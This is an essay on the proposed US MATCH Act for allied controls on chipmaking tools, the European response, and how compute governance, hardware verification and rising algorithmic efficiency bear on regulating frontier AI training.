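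In *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), Moolenaar's committee found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 on tools from the five largest toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA). That was 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the five companies' sales. The total does not measure how much advanced capacity China gained, because it includes many tools for simple chips and Chinese fabs were stockpiling. The committee also found that, because national rules differed, Dutch and Japanese companies could legally sell to some Chinese buyers that American companies could not. This finding bears more directly on whether the allies act together.

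### The MATCH Act

Members of both American parties responded in April 2026 by introducing a bill in the US House of Representatives that would put a deadline on the bargaining, the *MATCH Act* (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act). The draft of 27 March gives officials 60 days to list the tools that count as chokepoints. A tool qualifies if no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba) makes it in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. This is close to Hunt's idea of a chokepoint. Immersion DUV machines go on the list whatever their precision.

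American officials would then ask the allies to refuse licences for the listed tools anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned fabs. They would also ask the allies to refuse almost any item, and all servicing, to particular facilities, including every advanced Chinese fab, the older fabs of companies such as SMIC and Huawei, and China's toolmakers. Because it covers the toolmakers, the bill would close much of the gap in controls on foreign components.

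The allies would have 150 days to comply after the bill became law. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps to comply. After that, Washington would have to apply its own controls to the equipment of any ally that had not complied. It could lift these controls when the ally adopted equivalent rules, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened those rules. The law would expire after five years.

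The United States would claim authority over any foreign machine with any controlled American content, and over any machine containing a chip presumably made with American technology or tools. ASML could take every American part out of its immersion machine and still need an American licence, because the machine's electronics contain chips, and chip fabs all over the world use American tools.

The servicing ban might matter most in the next few years. Refusing to sell China more DUV machines would not stop it from using the ones it already has. The draft's definition of servicing covers repairs, software updates, training and remote advice, so foreign companies could no longer help keep the machines running. How fast output would fall depends on how many spare parts Chinese fabs have stored and how much maintenance their own engineers can do.

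Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that a later version of the bill dropped some restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies, but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion DUV machines.

### The argument over the bill

Supporters have a security argument and a commercial one. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, quoted him in an article attacking the bill, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Within months of his remark, fabs began testing Chinese-built immersion machines, but the machines are few and the tests are for 28-nanometre chips, so he may still be right about advanced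 chips.

The commercial argument is that American toolmakers lose business when Dutch or Japanese rivals can sell what they cannot. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets and says the bill's stated aims include ending this uneven treatment. Equal treatment would also ease one of Barbe and Hunt's worries, because American companies have less reason to move abroad if their foreign competitors face the same limits.

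The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's extraterritorial part. Sjoerdsma (2026), the foreign trade minister, told the Dutch parliament in June that every country is responsible for its own laws. He accepted the security concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but said that Dutch controls should be "surgical". He said that under European Union law, export controls apply to all countries alike and officials judge each application on its merits. The bill instead calls for a list of countries to which exports would normally be refused.

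This conflict may be easier to resolve than it sounds, because the March draft would accept any licensing policy with "the same practical effect", and Dutch law has not prevented the Netherlands from keeping EUV machines out of China. The Dutch government could treat immersion machines the same way without naming China in its rules. So it probably disagrees as much about which sales are dangerous, and who should decide, as about the form of the law.

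IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. ASML might also face penalties from both the US and China. In April 2026 China issued regulations against foreign extraterritorial laws and, according to Sjoerdsma, announced a list of organisations that help carry out such laws. A company that obeyed the American servicing ban could be added to that list.

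In June 2026 Sjoerdsma also took his objections to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and to members of Congress, as Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. By the end of November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that the EU was also considering how to retaliate.

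Šefčovič added that there was "no leakage" from European controls, but the bill's supporters mainly object to sales that European rules allow. The Dutch parliament made a more relevant argument when it wrote to American lawmakers that the bill could damage the technological lead it was meant to protect. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) called the intervention unusually coordinated.

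In early December the bill looked likely to pass. Its supporters had tied it to the American defence budget, and Congress was expected to vote in the middle of the month. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, said the bill had almost no chance of failing as long as it stayed tied to the budget. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extraordinarily unwise" and said that existing agreements were enough. If the bill becomes law at the end of December with the deadlines in the March draft, the Netherlands will have until the end of May 2027 to comply, or until late August with the extension.

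### Denial or agreement

Hunt's CSET work supports both sides of this dispute. He wanted governments to block exports of immersion DUV machines to China, as the bill would, while the Dutch government prefers to decide case by case. But he wanted governments to act by agreement, and he advised against the extraterritorial controls on which the bill relies.

One can defend the bill as a way to reach agreement, because it starts with diplomacy and Washington may withdraw its own controls from an ally that adopts equivalent ones. In 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for the older immersion models, which suggests that an American claim of authority can lead to an allied rule. But that change covered two models and left the Dutch free to approve sales. The bill would require a policy of refusing sales to an entire country and an end to most servicing, and five other EU governments now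 publicly support the Netherlands.

Barbe and Hunt's warning about companies designing out American technology applies only partly. Under the March draft, ASML could not escape American authority by replacing a few parts, so the controls would be hard to avoid for years. To escape them altogether, ASML would need chips made without any American tools, which is far more than one company can arrange, though governments might try. On 2 December, Jetten criticised the bill in Paris, where he was attending a European summit on reducing dependence on other countries. ASML was among the companies behind the summit. The summit had wider aims than avoiding export controls, so it is only weak evidence of the reaction that Barbe and Hunt predicted.

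The choice also depends on how soon China can build good immersion machines in quantity. If that takes until the mid-2030s, as one forecast predicted, denying China foreign machines would restrict it for all five years of the law, which might be worth a dispute with the Netherlands. If Chinese machines are ready by 2029, the restriction would lose much of its value by then, but the dispute could continue. The United States would then need Dutch and Japanese help to restrict whatever China still could not make, starting with EUV, on which the allies already agree.

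## From chip supply to influence over frontier AI

If the Netherlands and Japan keep acting with the United States, the three governments can limit how many advanced chips China makes. This gives them influence over frontier AI only if frontier AI needs large numbers of those chips and governments can find out what people do with them.

Compute governance means using access to compute, or knowledge of who has it, to influence how people develop and use AI. Denying chips to a rival country is one form of it. A government can also give university researchers cheap computing time, or make companies at home report large training runs. Export restrictions alone don't limit what a government's own companies can train.

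### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out what has become the standard argument for governing AI through compute. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy once someone has published or stolen them. Compute is easier to govern because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

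Compute is detectable because frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips in large data centres. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated in chip design, fabrication and lithography. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and TSMC did about 90% of the most advanced foundry work in 2020.

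Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, for example by making cloud companies report their biggest customers. Governments could also steer compute towards beneficial uses, and they could enforce safety rules by cutting off access to compute for a developer that broke them. Export controls were one of four policies on compute that governments had already adopted, along with building domestic capacity, subsidising access and requiring reports on large training runs.

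By 2024 there was strong evidence that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and larger training runs had reliably produced better models. Sastry and colleagues wanted rules on training as well as use, because one copy of a finished model can run on a few chips and governments would struggle to find every copy. But they warned that training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and that any threshold would need to change as algorithms improved.

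### Hunt's place in this literature

Hunt, Khan and their CSET colleagues had already documented how concentrated the supply chain is. Sastry and colleagues cite other CSET reports and two works that Khan co-wrote, including one about keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips, but they cite nothing by Hunt. They rely mostly on journalism, market data and competition authorities for evidence of the concentration. Hunt's research therefore supports one premise of compute governance, but there is little sign that the field grew out of it.

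Hunt came closest to the idea in his 2021 testimony, when he told the subcommittee that chips specialised for machine learning lacked some of the security features of general-purpose chips. He asked the government to fund "secure enclaves or other security guarantees" for them. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a chip where code and data stay protected even from the computer's owner.

Hunt presented this as a way to make AI chips more secure, which he said mattered to the intelligence community, the rest of government and many private companies. He did not suggest using enclaves to check what anyone was training, although his source, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and others, was about how AI developers could prove claims about their own systems. An enclave might, for instance, let a company prove to a regulator, without handing over the model, that a training run had stayed below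 a limit. Brundage was later one of the main contributors to the 2024 paper, which develops this use of enclaves.

### What chips can prove so far

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods for monitoring or restricting AI according to how close they were to working. The table shows some of them.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in April 2026 |
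|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a site probably holds a large cluster | Usable now |
| Classifying jobs by their power and network use | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now with cooperative customers |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Secure enclaves | Facts about a training run, such as its size | Needs research |
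| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations a chip has done | Needs research |

The location check times a chip's reply to a cryptographic challenge from a trusted server. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check could expose a smuggled chip but would not show what the chip was computing.

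How chips are being used is much harder to establish. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chip already has a secure enclave, but according to research that Ansari cites, it could not yet protect a job spread across many chips, as frontier training is. Tamper-resistant counters would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to come into wide use.

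For now, regulators depend on developers' own figures for training compute. Ansari concludes that the methods an international treaty would need most are the least developed. A government that sells chips to a rival therefore cannot yet reliably verify that the rival keeps to a limit on training, though it can already deny the rival chips.

### Restraint and national advantage

Two recent proposals would use the supply chain to govern AI in general. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should keep the option of stopping frontier development if they come to think it is too dangerous. To stop it, they would ban training above a compute limit, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip and verify one another's compliance.

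Barnett proposes using export controls on chipmaking tools to keep the number of advanced fabs small, so that inspectors would have fewer to watch. He recommends letting the tools spread only to countries likely to accept verification later. Hunt also wanted to control these tools, but his aim was to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. Barnett's limits would also apply to American companies.

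Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether countries met them. Countries that met the standards could import large numbers of the best AI chips, and the others could qualify later. Belfield thinks chip trade could be easier to police than nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. A registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies.

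Keeping EUV machines out of China serves both national advantage and restraint, but the two aims conflict over what the United States should do with its lead. To stay ahead, American companies should train larger models while China cannot. Under a policy of restraint, they may have to stop training larger models, and China has to agree to inspections. Barnett expects any agreement to be built around the United States and China, but years of American controls could make China less willing to join one.

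Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies alone, and he accepts that China might see his agreement as hostile. He replies that existing controls cut China off from the best chips, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain access. But China would have less reason to accept inspections for foreign chips once it could make enough good ones itself. Controls that speed up Chinese toolmaking would therefore weaken his plan as well as Hunt's.

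### How many chips does a frontier model need?

Suppose a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations to train. In practice, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Training the model in that time would therefore take about 32,000 H100s. They would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with about 5,400 chips and 7 megawatts. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold, which would give very different chip and power figures.

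| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| 60 times | 32,000 | 540 | 9 |

The smallest numbers in the table are probably too low. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help most in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. After one year of sixfold progress, the training run in the table would still take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so this may make little difference at first, but it would matter more as the runs became smaller. A developer with few chips also has to learn the new methods, which leading companies may keep secret.

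Rising training efficiency undermines Barnett's aim more than Hunt's. If one country has six times as many chips as another and both adopt a better algorithm, the first keeps its sixfold lead. But a government that wants to stop anyone from training a particular dangerous model must monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett therefore also wants to restrict research that makes training more efficient, which chip controls alone cannot do. He thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if efficiency kept improving unchecked, for example once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

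### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law on frontier AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵, which in the example above means about 3,200 chips for 90 days.

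*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because developers might train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more compute. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods had cut the requirement to a third, so matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show that the disclosure does not establish how much compute the most capable models need.

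A company also uses compute for much more than its final training runs. McCandlish himself said that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50% after accounting for the growth in research compute, and concludes that this favours rules limiting such compute.

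Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that a company could show it was keeping to a limit by logging every chip-hour by type of work and publishing the totals. In their example, the share of compute spent on making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. By Tadepalli's formula, that would slow software progress by about 42% if research labour stayed the same. The slowdown could be larger in practice, because AI systems now do some of that labour and need chips too.

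Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Companies have begun to publish some of this information, which gives the public some visibility without denying anyone chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

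Another option is to limit a result of training instead of the compute used for it. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in response but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Governments also could not work out the loss from chip sales or electricity use, so they would depend on access to the company.

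Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has a related doubt about compute thresholds. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules should generally apply to large AI companies, identified for example by their research spending, rather than to individual models above a threshold. That would avoid the problem of capable models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But it works best for companies within a government's jurisdiction. Control over chips may be one of the few kinds of leverage a government has over developers abroad.

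### China's access to chips and models

American control of chips has not left Chinese developers far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, three months of progress equals only about a 1.6-fold increase in training compute. A Chinese company could close that gap with somewhat more chips or slightly better methods.

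The comparison uses benchmark scores of released models, so it leaves out any stronger models that American companies haven't released. It also doesn't show how much each country can do with its models. Sastry and colleagues noted that most AI compute goes into running models, not training them. A country short of chips may train a nearly equal model but be unable to offer it to as many customers or run as many AI agents on research. Having more compute to run models matters for economic and military competition. It is much less useful for preventing a dangerous capability from spreading, because a three-month delay gives governments little time to respond, and anyone can copy a model with downloadable weights.

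The United States has also become more willing to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers there, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 far exceeds both limits that Washington set in October 2022. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so roughly 32,000 of them could complete the 10²⁶ training run in 90 days.

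These sales bring American policy closer to Khan's advice to withhold the tools but sell most of the chips. But he also wanted to keep chips out of weapons and surveillance, which is difficult once they are in Chinese data centres. Barnett warns that legal sales, like smuggling, can leave too many chips in places where nobody can track them. He would rather have most customers rent computing time from large cloud companies, which can monitor customers' use and cut them off. Belfield's agreement would also allow sales, but only if the buyer's government accepted safety standards and inspections. The terms Trump announced give the United States a share of the revenue.
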